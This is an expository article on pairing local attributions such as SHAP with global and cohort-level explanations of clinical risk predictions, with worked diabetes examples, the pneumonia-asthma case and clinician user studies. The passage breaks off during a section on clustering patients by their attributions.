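# Combining Local and Global Explanations of Predicted Risk for Clinicians Without Machine Learning Training

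## Two ways to explain a predicted risk

A clinical risk model estimates how likely a patient is to develop a disease, or suffer another outcome, within a stated period. Its developers fit it to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The model then computes a probability, the *predicted risk*, from a new patient's measurements. Some models are short enough to work out by hand, but others are too large for anyone to follow by reading the formula. For example, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes a kidney disease model trained on 333 features (input measurements) that adds up the outputs of 2,300 decision trees for each prediction.

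A nurse or physician who receives a risk of 73% from such a model may want to know where the number came from. A *local explanation* accounts for that patient's predicted risk. A *global explanation* describes how the model, or the data behind it, behaves across a group of patients. The survey *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) makes the same distinction between explaining an individual's prediction and summarizing the entire model. Such a summary can show the effect of certain risk factors across a *cohort*, meaning the patients whose records trained the model or serve as the comparison group.

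PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk, has a global explanation of this kind. About a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use the model, which has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) describes it piece by piece, stating, for example, that each additional year of age raises the risk by roughly 7–8%. Such statements help explain PREDICT as a whole, but not why a particular 58-year-old has a high score.

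A *combined display* puts a local and a global explanation of the same prediction on one screen. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of the idea for clinicians and presents a diabetes dashboard built around it. The paper is written for "non-expert users", meaning people who have specialised in some field but lack knowledge of machine learning, who may include clinicians with thirty years of practice.

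### One patient and three features

Suppose a model predicts the onset of type 2 diabetes from blood glucose, waist circumference and physical inactivity. All three are on a standardised scale, where 0 is the cohort's mean and one unit is one standard deviation. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not):

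log-odds = −1.5 + 1.2 × glucose + 0.6 × waist + 0.4 × inactivity

Log-odds convert to a risk through the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A patient who is average in everything has log-odds of −1.5, which is a risk of 18%. For a patient with glucose at +2, waist at −0.5 and inactivity at +1, glucose contributes +2.4 to the log-odds, waist −0.3 and inactivity +0.4. Adding these to −1.5 gives log-odds of 1.0, which is a predicted risk of 73%.

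Each of those three contributions is an *attribution*, a number for how much one feature raised or lowered the prediction relative to a baseline. The example is easy because the model is itself a sum. For models that are not, the most widely used method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. SHAP begins with the prediction one would expect while knowing nothing about the patient. It then reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected prediction moves at each step, and averages each feature's movements over every possible order. In symbols, the attribution of feature i is

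φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over all M! orders, S is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that within the class of additive explanations (a base value plus one number per feature) this is the only rule with three properties. The attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature whose effect grows when the model changes never loses credit for it.

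For a linear model with independent features, the averaging simplifies, and a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the amount by which the patient's value is above or below the mean. Logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, so the +2.4, −0.3 and +0.4 above are exactly the patient's SHAP values on that scale.

On the percentage scale, the order does matter. Starting from the all-average patient's risk of 18%, adding waist first lowers the risk to 14%, while adding it straight after glucose lowers the risk from 71% to 65%. Averaging over all six orders gives glucose +53 percentage points, waist −5 and inactivity +7, which add up to the 55-point difference between 18% and 73%. These numbers also depend on the starting point the designer chooses. Starting from the cohort's average risk would give somewhat different numbers for the same patient and model. With independent,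 normally distributed features, that average is about 25%, which is higher than the average patient's risk because the logistic curve is not a straight line.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every feature attribution depends on assumptions. They ask authors to always state the baseline and the output scale. They also collect misreadings from published applied papers, two of which the example illustrates. One is to read glucose's +2.4 as the amount added by one more unit of glucose, which is 1.2. The other is to treat the +2.4 as evidence about whether a drug that lowered this patient's glucose would prevent diabetes. The model learned associations in records, not the effects of treatment.

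Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in medicine, where large waists and high glucose tend to go together. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of SHAP that give different results when features are correlated. The interventional version ignores the correlation, and for a linear model it keeps the simple formula. The observational version accounts for it. Suppose glucose and waist have a correlation of 0.5. For a patient whose glucose is +2, we would then expect a waist of about +1, but the actual waist is −0.5. The observational version therefore gives waist a contribution of −0.75 instead of −0.3, and glucose +2.85 instead of +2.4, even though the patient, the model and the predicted risk are the same.

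Chen and colleagues found a more extreme case in survey data on 25,535 people in the United States. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist, but not body mass index. Observational SHAP still assigned importance to body mass index because it correlates with features the model uses. They regard both versions of SHAP as legitimate, the interventional one for explaining a particular model and the observational one for learning about the world. A clinician without machine learning training cannot tell from a bar chart which version it shows.

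### From one patient to the cohort

Local attributions can also be combined into a global explanation. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues compute them for everyone in a dataset and average their absolute values for each feature. If the three features in the example follow a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is about 0.80 standard deviations, so the average absolute attributions are about 0.96 for glucose, 0.48 for waist and 0.32 for inactivity.

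Waist therefore ranks second in the cohort, but it lowers this patient's predicted risk. Inactivity ranks last in the cohort, yet it matters slightly more than waist for this patient. Both rankings are correct, because a factor's importance across a cohort can differ from its importance for one patient. A clinician who had seen only the global ranking might reasonably have started a conversation about weight with this patient, whose waist is below average.

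The gap can be much wider in real data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues trained a mortality model on 14,407 people and 79 features, and found many medical tests whose attributions were near zero for most people and very large for a few. Such features can have low global importance and still be "extremely important for specific individuals". The same measurement can also affect the predicted risk differently. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raised it more in younger people than in older ones. An average of absolute attributions hides these differences, as well as whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. They therefore prefer a plot with one dot per person, which shows the direction and spread of the attributions.

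### Explaining the model or explaining the data

The explanations so far describe what the model does with its inputs. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) calls these explanations *model-centric*, with SHAP importance as its example, and contrasts them with *data-centric* explanations, which look for patterns in the training data. A data-centric explanation of the example patient might show that the glucose reading is higher than about 98% of the cohort's. Either kind can be local or global, so a display can show four types of explanation.

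| | About the model | About the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Glucose +2.4, waist −0.3, inactivity +0.4 | Glucose above about 98% of the cohort, waist above 31%, inactivity above 84% |
| **Global** | Average absolute attributions of 0.96, 0.48 and 0.32 | How each feature is distributed in the cohort, and who the cohort's patients are |

One chart can cover the whole right-hand column by showing a curve of the cohort's glucose values with a mark where the patient falls. But a patient's position in the cohort does not show how much a feature influences the prediction. A patient could be at the 99th percentile of a feature with a coefficient of zero. Separate curves for each feature also don't show how features vary together. If glucose and waist were independent, about 70 patients in a cohort of 10,000 would have glucose at least as high as this patient's and a waist at least as small.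 With a correlation of 0.5, about 6 would. The curves for glucose and waist would look the same in both cohorts, although the second has far fewer patients like this one for the model to learn from.

*Counterfactual explanations* are also local and describe the model, stating which changes to a patient's values would change the prediction. The example patient's predicted risk would drop to 50% if glucose fell from +2 to about +1.17, or if inactivity fell from +1 to −1.5. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which set out the idea for automated decisions, calls for the smallest possible change and notes that what counts as small depends on how distance is measured. The change in glucose is smaller in standard deviations, but a patient might find it easier to start walking. Like attributions, counterfactual explanations neither require nor provide knowledge of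 cause and effect. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compared counterfactuals, attributions and rules, all local explanations, for a model of patient deterioration.

### The case for showing both

Bhattacharya and colleagues presented local explanations in the context of global ones to address two earlier claims. Bove and colleagues found that non-expert users prefer local explanations, which justify a single decision. Dazeley and colleagues argued that such explanations seldom give non-experts enough insight into a model's reasoning for them to accept it.

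The argument for combining local and global explanations is that a clinician needs both to judge whether the reasons behind a predicted risk of 73% are good ones, and so whether to act on it. The local explanation gives the reasons: glucose raises the risk most, inactivity raises it a little, and waist size lowers it. But the clinician cannot tell from these numbers whether the model always relies this heavily on glucose, or whether waist size lowers the risk because this patient's waist is small or because the model treats a large waist as protective. A global explanation answers both questions if it keeps the direction of effects, and one that includes the data also shows what sort of patients the model learned from. A global explanation alone, however, cannot show why this patient's risk is high.

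The argument is weaker than it looks for a model as small as the example. The three coefficients are a complete global explanation, and multiplying them by the patient's values gives the local one, so showing the local explanation saves arithmetic but adds no information. The argument is stronger for a model like the one with 2,300 trees, where no short global summary determines an individual's predicted risk.

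It also rests on premises that only evidence can support, including that the added view contains something the clinician does not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people made judgements with help from an AI system. Explanations improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive but barely helped people classify a text's sentiment. The reanalysis attributes the weak result to explanations that contained little information beyond what people could already see. Similarly, a physician learns little from a global ranking that shows glucose predicts diabetes, but would learn something new from being told that the cohort included hardly anyone over 75.

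Reading both explanations also takes effort. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a study of how explanation methods relate to one another, cites an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which longer explanations took more time and sometimes kept people from drawing the right conclusions. The paper suggests reducing this effort by replacing local explanations with global ones, whereas a combined display keeps both. Readers of a combined display must also understand that "waist ranks second" and "waist lowers this patient's risk" do not contradict each other.

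The two views also have to describe the same model faithfully. If a designer takes the local numbers from one attribution method and the global ranking from another, the reader may see a conflict caused only by the difference in methods. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues in which different methods' feature rankings for the same prediction had a median correlation below 0.5.

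The premise that matters most for patients is that seeing both local and global explanations helps a clinician tell good predictions from bad ones. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn that an explanation can persuade while giving little evidence that the prediction is dependable. This concern applies to paired explanations too, because the global one shows whether a prediction was made in the model's typical way, and if the model has a systematic fault, the resulting errors will also look typical.

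### What a study can measure

Researchers have tested explanations against several outcomes, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others. The simplest is *preference*, which is the display the clinician would rather have. *Self-reported understanding* is how strongly the clinician agrees with a statement such as "I understand why the risk is high", usually on a scale of one to seven. *Tested understanding* is measured with a question that has a right answer. For the example patient, the question could be whether the predicted risk would rise or fall if the waist measurement were average (it would rise, from 73% to 79%).

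An explanation can make people more confident that they can predict an algorithm's output without making them better at predicting it. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) reports an experiment in which 400 adults in France imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan. One group got no explanation, another got SHAP-style attributions for the refusal, a third got counterfactuals, and the fourth got the full points table of a simple additive model, which amounts to a global explanation. Participants rated how well they could predict the algorithm's output for a different application, then answered two questions that tested this. With no explanation, the average rating was 3.93 out of 7 and the average score was 0.78 out of 2. Attributions raised the rating to 4.31 but left the score almost unchanged at 0.80. Counterfactuals raised the rating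 to 4.36 and lowered the score to 0.56. The points table raised both, to 5.02 and 1.22.

However, participants who saw the attributions did best on questions about which way a feature had pushed the prediction in their own case, with 1.52 right answers against 1.36 for those who saw the points table and 1.06 for those who saw no explanation. This roughly fits the pairing argument, which predicts that each kind of explanation is good for its own kind of question. The support is indirect because no group saw both kinds, the points table described a simpler model than the attributions did, and the participants were consumers thinking about credit.

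People can also underrate their own understanding. *Better Together?* (2024), a study of novices discussing an AI system, found that explanations improved understanding in ways that participants' own ratings contradicted. It suggests that people rate their understanding against the amount of information they are shown, so a fuller explanation makes them more aware of what they have not grasped. A combined display shows more information, so it could well lower clinicians' ratings of their understanding even when it helps them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 user studies, found that explanations generally raised self-reported understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding.

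How often people use an explanation is a poor measure of whether they understand it. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly opened the SHAP explanations of their rosters, and those who opened them more often were more satisfied. The researchers did not check whether the nurses read the rankings correctly.

*Self-reported trust* is an attitude towards the model, and reliance is what a person does with its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates the two because people can trust a system that simply agrees with them, or follow one they distrust. *Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure it, most of the 22 studies the paper reviews recorded a person's own decision first, then showed the AI's advice and let the person revise. Researchers can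 then count how often people with a wrong first answer switched to correct advice, and how often people with a right first answer kept it despite bad advice.

*Decision accuracy*, the share of final decisions that are correct, cannot show on its own whether clinicians are better at recognising a model's errors. Suppose a clinician judges 70 of 100 patients correctly and a model gets 80 right. If the clinician copies the model every time, accuracy rises from 70% to 80% without the clinician catching any of the model's 20 errors. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, people gained more from AI when it came with an explanation (p = 0.002), which supports providing explanations. But the strongest predictor of whether AI helped was whether the person or the AI did better alone, and the combination beat unaided people by a wide margin only where the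 AI was stronger. Such gains can come from following the AI more often, without getting better at recognising when it is wrong.

An experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, shows that a second view can make people rely more on advice without good reason. The 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from a system that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more, although the system was right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. Seeing the assessments disagree had no effect. Pricing cars is very different from assessing diabetes risk, but a display that combines local and global explanations could lead clinicians to make the same mistake. If a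 patient's glucose has the largest attribution and also sits at the far end of the cohort's curve, the two charts look like independent evidence, even though both depend on the same glucose reading.

The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians performed substantially worse when the AI's recommendation was wrong, and often could not reliably tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but in some studies they made clinicians more willing to accept a mistake.

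## What a population view revealed in a pneumonia model, and what it can hide

A global explanation can expose a fault in a clinical model before anyone uses the model on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a well-known case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

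The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The project also tried a method that produces short, readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

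The link between asthma and lower risk contradicts what physicians know about asthma, but it matched the patient records. Hospitals had usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk could have led hospitals to send these patients home without the intensive care that had reduced their deaths.

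The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other patterns needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, for instance, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could change its asthma coefficient directly.

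### One set of terms for the cohort and the patient

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They used a *generalised additive model*, which adds up one term per feature on the log-odds scale, as logistic regression does, but lets each term be a curve instead of a straight line:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

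They also included ten terms for pairs of features and drew each term as a heat map. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest of decision trees (0.846), so they lost no accuracy by using a model they could read.

Plotting one of these terms for every value of its feature gives a global explanation. The curve for age is flat up to about 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The curve's value at one patient's age is that patient's attribution for age. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so a positive value means a higher risk than the baseline, which is about −2.2 in log-odds, or 10%. An 86-year-old with a fever above 41.5 °C gets +0.35 for age and about +1 for temperature. If the patient's other terms add up to zero, the total is −0.85, or a predicted risk of 30%.

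The local numbers are therefore points on the global curves, so a difference in method cannot make the two explanations conflict. Leaving aside the terms for pairs of features, the local numbers are also the patient's interventional SHAP values.

The model's asthma plot showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, which made the pattern easy to see. Other plots showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains them too. The heart rate curve showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the people who compiled the records had entered every normal rate as zero.

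### What one patient's explanation would have shown

Caruana and colleagues did not test whether clinicians could have spotted the asthma pattern from explanations of single patients, but this seems doubtful. Suppose asthma lowers the log-odds by 0.3 and 10% of patients have it. Once the term is centred on zero, patients with asthma get −0.27 and everyone else gets +0.03. Nine out of ten local explanations would therefore show a negligible number for asthma. The rest would show a modest reduction, as one of 56 terms, and many displays would omit it. For a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms, Caruana and colleagues had room to show only the six that raised each patient's risk most. A term that lowers risk would rarely appear in such a list.

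A clinician who did see the −0.27 might think it reflected something about that patient, such as mild and well-controlled asthma. The global plot rules this out because it shows the same reduction for every patient with asthma. In a more complex model, where the attribution for asthma can vary between patients, the clinician would have to compare many local explanations to find the pattern. A physician could still have questioned the model after seeing a single patient with asthma, but only if such a patient came in and the display included the asthma term.

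### A risk factor is not a cause

Asthma counts as a risk factor in this model because it helps predict death. It lowers the predicted risk, but that does not mean it protects patients. If 95% of asthma patients with pneumonia went to intensive care, where 5% died, and the rest were treated at home, where 20% died, the records would show a death rate of 5.75%, about half the rate for the whole dataset. That figure would be a good prediction for an asthma patient who will get the usual care, but less than a third of the true risk for one treated at home. Clinicians cannot see this difference in the curve or the patient's score, because treatment is not among the model's inputs.

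*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if the developers added the missing treatment variable and retrained the model, it would probably show asthma raising the risk. Caruana and colleagues also warn that adding or removing features can change the curves of the remaining features. But a model that helps decide whether to admit a patient has to make its prediction before anyone has chosen the treatment, so it can't use that treatment as an input.

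Intensive care may not fully explain why patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied people with severe sepsis who were all in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. A meta-analysis of Spanish data, *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, found that among people in hospital with COVID-19, those with asthma had 27% lower odds of dying. Hospitals may admit asthma patients when they are less ill, or the groups may differ in age or other ways. A global explanation can reveal such an association, but finding its cause requires other evidence.

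A feature can also predict an outcome because the outcome led to it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. All ten had an AUC of about 0.89. Two of the features were an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, both of which can result from medical care after a heart attack. Without these two features, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05. A clinician who saw a CT scan listed as an important feature could easily mistake it for an early warning sign.

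### Editing the curves

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool called GAM Changer for editing the curves of an additive model. They worked with a physician and used it to set the asthma effect in the pneumonia model to zero, which gives patients with asthma an average risk. They call this a conservative edit because the risk arguably should be above average. They could see from the plot that the asthma term was unsafe, but not what its value should be.

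They also removed a sudden drop in predicted risk after the age of 100. The physicians feared it would deprive very old people of care, and there was no solid evidence that it was real. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, and the model now wrongly classified two of them as likely to die. Another physician edited a sepsis model trained on 26,564 children, flattening a dip in risk at temperatures between 103 and 104 °F that may have reflected treatment. The physician preferred false alarms to missed cases, and Wang and colleagues say the edits would have been different if the physician had preferred missed cases. Each edit changes both the global curve and the explanations for the affected patients.

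In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) used a readable model to search for similar effects of medical practice. If clinicians start a treatment once a measurement passes a round number, patients just past that number may do better than patients just short of it, so the predicted risk can fall as the measurement gets worse. They found such breaks in real mortality data and report that the breaks persist despite advances in medicine.

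Bin Tareaf and colleagues edited their additive model to reduce a difference in how well it detected heart attacks in men and women. Without the two leaking features, the model was almost as accurate as the best of the ten (an AUC of 0.843 against 0.844). But at a single risk threshold, it detected 89.0% of heart attacks in men and only 75.4% in women. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to 4, and also adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced it to 1. Separate thresholds for men and women worked just as well without any editing. The additive model's contribution was to show that sex affected the predictions through interactions with age, general health and smoking.

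### How an average hides a rare condition

Plotting every term is practical for a model with 46 features. For larger models, designers often show only the ranking by average absolute attribution. A rare condition can rank low on that list even if it greatly changes the predicted risk for the few patients who have it.

Suppose the diabetes model from the previous section also included a condition that affects 2% of the cohort and has a coefficient of 3.0. An affected patient's attribution is 3.0 × (1 − 0.02) = +2.94, and everyone else's is 3.0 × (0 − 0.02) = −0.06. The average absolute attribution is 0.02 × 2.94 + 0.98 × 0.06 ≈ 0.12, so the condition ranks last, well below inactivity at 0.32. Yet for a patient who is average in everything else, having the condition raises the predicted risk from 18% to 81%.

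In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues studied how people use these rankings. They interviewed ten machine learning developers, all of whom relied on rankings by average absolute attribution, though some knew that averages can miss rare but influential features. The researchers then proposed three alternatives. The *range* is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest attribution. The *typical range* is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which leaves out extreme cases. The *frequency in the top three* is the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest attributions.

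In an income model, capital gains ranked third by average absolute attribution, at 0.73, but were in the top three for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours averaged 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. In a mortality model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range, so the red cell count may have mattered only for a few outliers.

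Applied to the diabetes example, with 10,000 patients and normally distributed measurements, three of the four statistics give roughly these values:

| Feature | Average absolute attribution | Range | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.96 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| Waist | 0.48 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Inactivity | 0.32 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Rare condition | 0.12 | 3.0 | 0 |

Measured by range, the condition is almost level with inactivity. The typical range hides it completely, because both percentiles fall among the 98% of patients who don't have it. The frequency in the top three is not very informative with only four features, but in a large model it would be close to 2%. For an affected patient, though, the local explanation would show the condition as one of the longest bars, which is a good reason to show that explanation alongside the global ranking.

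Seven of the ten developers took part in the main study. Okeson and colleagues showed them the usual ranking for one of the two models, asked what the model had learned, then showed them all four rankings and asked again. Five talked about using disagreements between the rankings to learn about the model or to start looking for errors. One participant looked into a high-ranking blood pressure feature and found patients with a diastolic pressure below 20, which was probably a data error.

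The extra rankings also made participants less sure of their understanding. One, a physician doing a doctorate in machine learning, said the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Another was confused about which ranking to trust. Okeson and colleagues wanted to reduce overconfidence, so they count this as a good result. But everyone saw the single ranking first, and being asked the same question twice may have caused some of the doubt. The study also did not test whether anyone's understanding had become more accurate. Several participants worried about the time needed to compare rankings. Comparing four would probably be harder for a clinician who has never used SHAP and has a patient waiting.

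### The same patient in a different cohort

Attributions depend on the baseline, and therefore on the cohort used to set it. Suppose a diabetes clinic compares the example patient (glucose +2, waist −0.5, inactivity +1) with its own patients, whose mean glucose is also +2 and whose mean waist and inactivity are still 0.

| | General cohort | Clinic cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline log-odds | −1.5 (18%) | +0.9 (71%) |
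| Glucose | +2.4 | 0 |
| Waist | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Inactivity | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Predicted risk | 73% | 73% |

The model and the predicted risk are the same, but the baseline now includes the main reason for the high risk. The patient's glucose ranks in the middle of the cohort instead of at about the 98th percentile. Glucose can also drop from first to last in the global ranking if it varies much less within the clinic. With a standard deviation of 0.3, its average absolute attribution is about 0.29. A clinician who sees a zero next to glucose could conclude that it has no effect on this patient's risk, but the model's prediction would fall from 73% to 20% if the patient's glucose were at the general mean.

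*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) gives a real example from a model of fifteen-year mortality. When a 74-year-old man was compared with the general population, his age and sex contributed most to his predicted risk. When he was compared with other older men, sex no longer contributed, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more, because he was active for his age.

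Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the *reference class problem*. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) describes it as arising when we want the probability of a single event that we can classify in several ways, and the probability depends on the classification. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses an example in which only 10 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid to get in. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is both a scout and a Canadian. The probability that he did not pay is 99% based on everyone at the rodeo, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians, and there is no data on other Canadian scouts.

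Hájek argues that this problem affects every interpretation of probability that gives useful guidance, not just the frequency interpretation, as many people think. He proposes that a probability is always the probability of something given something else. On this view, a patient has no single true risk apart from the information it is conditional on. Hájek accepts that this does not tell anyone which class to use when making a decision.

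Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about models that make predictions for many people. If two models disagree about a substantial share of patients, those patients' outcomes can show that at least one model is wrong, and developers can use this to improve it. The problem remains for a single patient, and their solution doesn't help with choosing a cohort for an explanation. Both columns in the table above give the same predicted risk, so no outcome could show that one of them is wrong.

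### Whether a clear label is enough

One reply is that the problem disappears if the designer chooses the cohort well and labels it clearly. Attributions relative to the clinic's patients correctly explain why this patient's risk differs from theirs. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) notes that people need access to the comparison data to interpret SHAP values usefully, which supports labeling the cohort. To choose the cohort, Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest grouping patients by meaningful characteristics they cannot change, such as age and sex. The explanation then gives less weight to those characteristics and more to things the patient might be able to change.

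The reply works well when the clinician's question is clear. Someone deciding whether a patient needs a diabetes check would want a comparison with the general population, while a specialist deciding which clinic patient to see first would want a comparison with the clinic's other patients. A label such as "compared with patients at this clinic, whose average glucose is high" would also make the zero much harder to misread.

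Several cohorts can be reasonable comparisons for the same patient, such as men of the same age, people with the same glucose level or patients at the same clinic, and each gives different attributions. Combining these criteria makes the group more similar to the patient but also smaller, until too few people are left for a reliable comparison. A label shows which cohort the designer chose, but not how the explanation would change with another. A display could show two cohorts side by side, but the clinician would have more to read.

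Labeling the cohort would not have solved the problem in the pneumonia model either. The label "Compared with 14,199 patients with pneumonia" is accurate, but it leaves out that the patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care.

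## Three ways to relate one patient to a cohort

After choosing a cohort, designers can relate a patient to it in three ways. The simplest is to show the cohort's typical risk beside the patient's own. Another is to sort the cohort into subgroups and show which one the patient resembles. A more elaborate method, published in 2026, uses rules that a model learned from the cohort. It scores each of the patient's risk factors by how often that factor appears in the rules that apply to the patient.

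### A baseline risk beside the predicted risk

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) uses a model that predicts whether a child in intensive care will die in hospital. The model is a random forest of 100 decision trees, trained on 2015 admissions to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, and it had an AUC of 0.94 on the 2016 admissions. It uses 146 features, and one blood test or vital sign can supply several of them, such as the latest creatinine result and its rise since the lowest value.

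The researchers built five prototype displays, each with a predicted risk and its SHAP explanation, and discussed them with 21 nurses and physicians in three focus groups. Participants said a predicted risk of 40% would concern them more if they knew the baseline risk was 2%, and they asked for the baseline to be more prominent. Barda (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of User-Centered Explanations for Machine Learning Model Predictions*, quotes one participant who found even a 12% risk concerning because the child was "10 times more likely to die than the average child in our ICU".

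If the printed baseline is the one SHAP starts from, the attributions account for the whole difference between the baseline risk and the patient's predicted risk, which is 38 percentage points in the participants' example. All participants wanted percentages. One prototype used odds, and a participant took out a calculator to convert them.

Participants also preferred one bar per measurement to one bar per feature, because they had less to process. One participant looking at a grouped chart noticed that an 8% risk was "being driven largely by this neuro bucket" and wanted to know what was happening there. Designers can group SHAP values by adding them, but the sum can hide opposing effects. If one blood pressure feature adds 6 points and another subtracts 5, a net bar of +1 makes blood pressure look unimportant. The final display therefore adds up increases and decreases separately within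 each group.

That display shows the predicted and baseline risks at the top and the grouped bars below. Hovering over a bar shows the individual features, and clicking it shows the underlying test results over time. Nurses had also asked for the trend in risk, since a child whose risk has been high for days may be less worrying than one with a lower risk that has just risen. The researchers left the trend out because they were designing an explanation of single predictions.

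A baseline is a very limited global explanation. It gives the typical risk in the cohort but doesn't show how the model reaches its predictions. At least one participant asked to see what the model had learned about the relationship between age and vital signs.

Barda then tested the final display with 15 physicians, most of them residents and fellows. Each reviewed six cases, two in each of three conditions, and decided whether the child needed to be seen urgently. They were right in 69% of cases with no model, 73% with a predicted risk and the model's inputs, and 87% with the full display. The improvement from no model to the full display could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Barda calculated that a study this small would reliably detect an effect only if physicians got about 95% of cases right with the display. The display had no significant effect on their confidence or on how long they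 took.

Their opinions differed much more. Fourteen of the 15 thought a system with the full display would be useful in their job, compared with five for the prediction alone. But nobody used the same display without the baseline, so the study can't show what the baseline contributed.

### Subgroups with similar reasons for their risk

A single baseline treats the cohort as one group, although two patients can have the same risk for very different reasons. Excoffier, Escriva and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanation-Based Method for Healthcare Risk Stratification*, use local explanations to find subgroups of patients who are alike in both their level of risk and the reasons for it. Their algorithm has three steps:

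1. Train a model that gives every patient in the cohort a predicted risk. They used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees.
2. Compute the SHAP values for every patient, so that each patient becomes a list of numbers, one per feature.
3. Cluster those lists with the K-medoids algorithm. It chooses k real patients as centres, called medoids, and assigns everyone else to the nearest one. It then looks for centres that reduce the total distance between patients and their medoids.

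To choose k, they ran the clustering with different numbers of subgroups and compared the *silhouette* scores. For one patient, the silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other patients in the same subgroup, and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other subgroup. A value near 1 means that the patient clearly belongs where the algorithm put them, and a value near 0 means that they are on a border. The best k is the one with the highest average.

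The diabetes model from earlier shows why the algorithm clusters attributions instead of measurements. The example patient's attributions were +2.4, −0.3 and +0.4, for a risk of 73%. Suppose a second patient, Ben, is the same height and has glucose at +0.5, waist at +2 and inactivity at +1.75. His attributions are +0.6, +1.2 and +0.7, which give the same risk. A third patient, Carla, has the same three measurements as the example patient but is three standard deviations taller.

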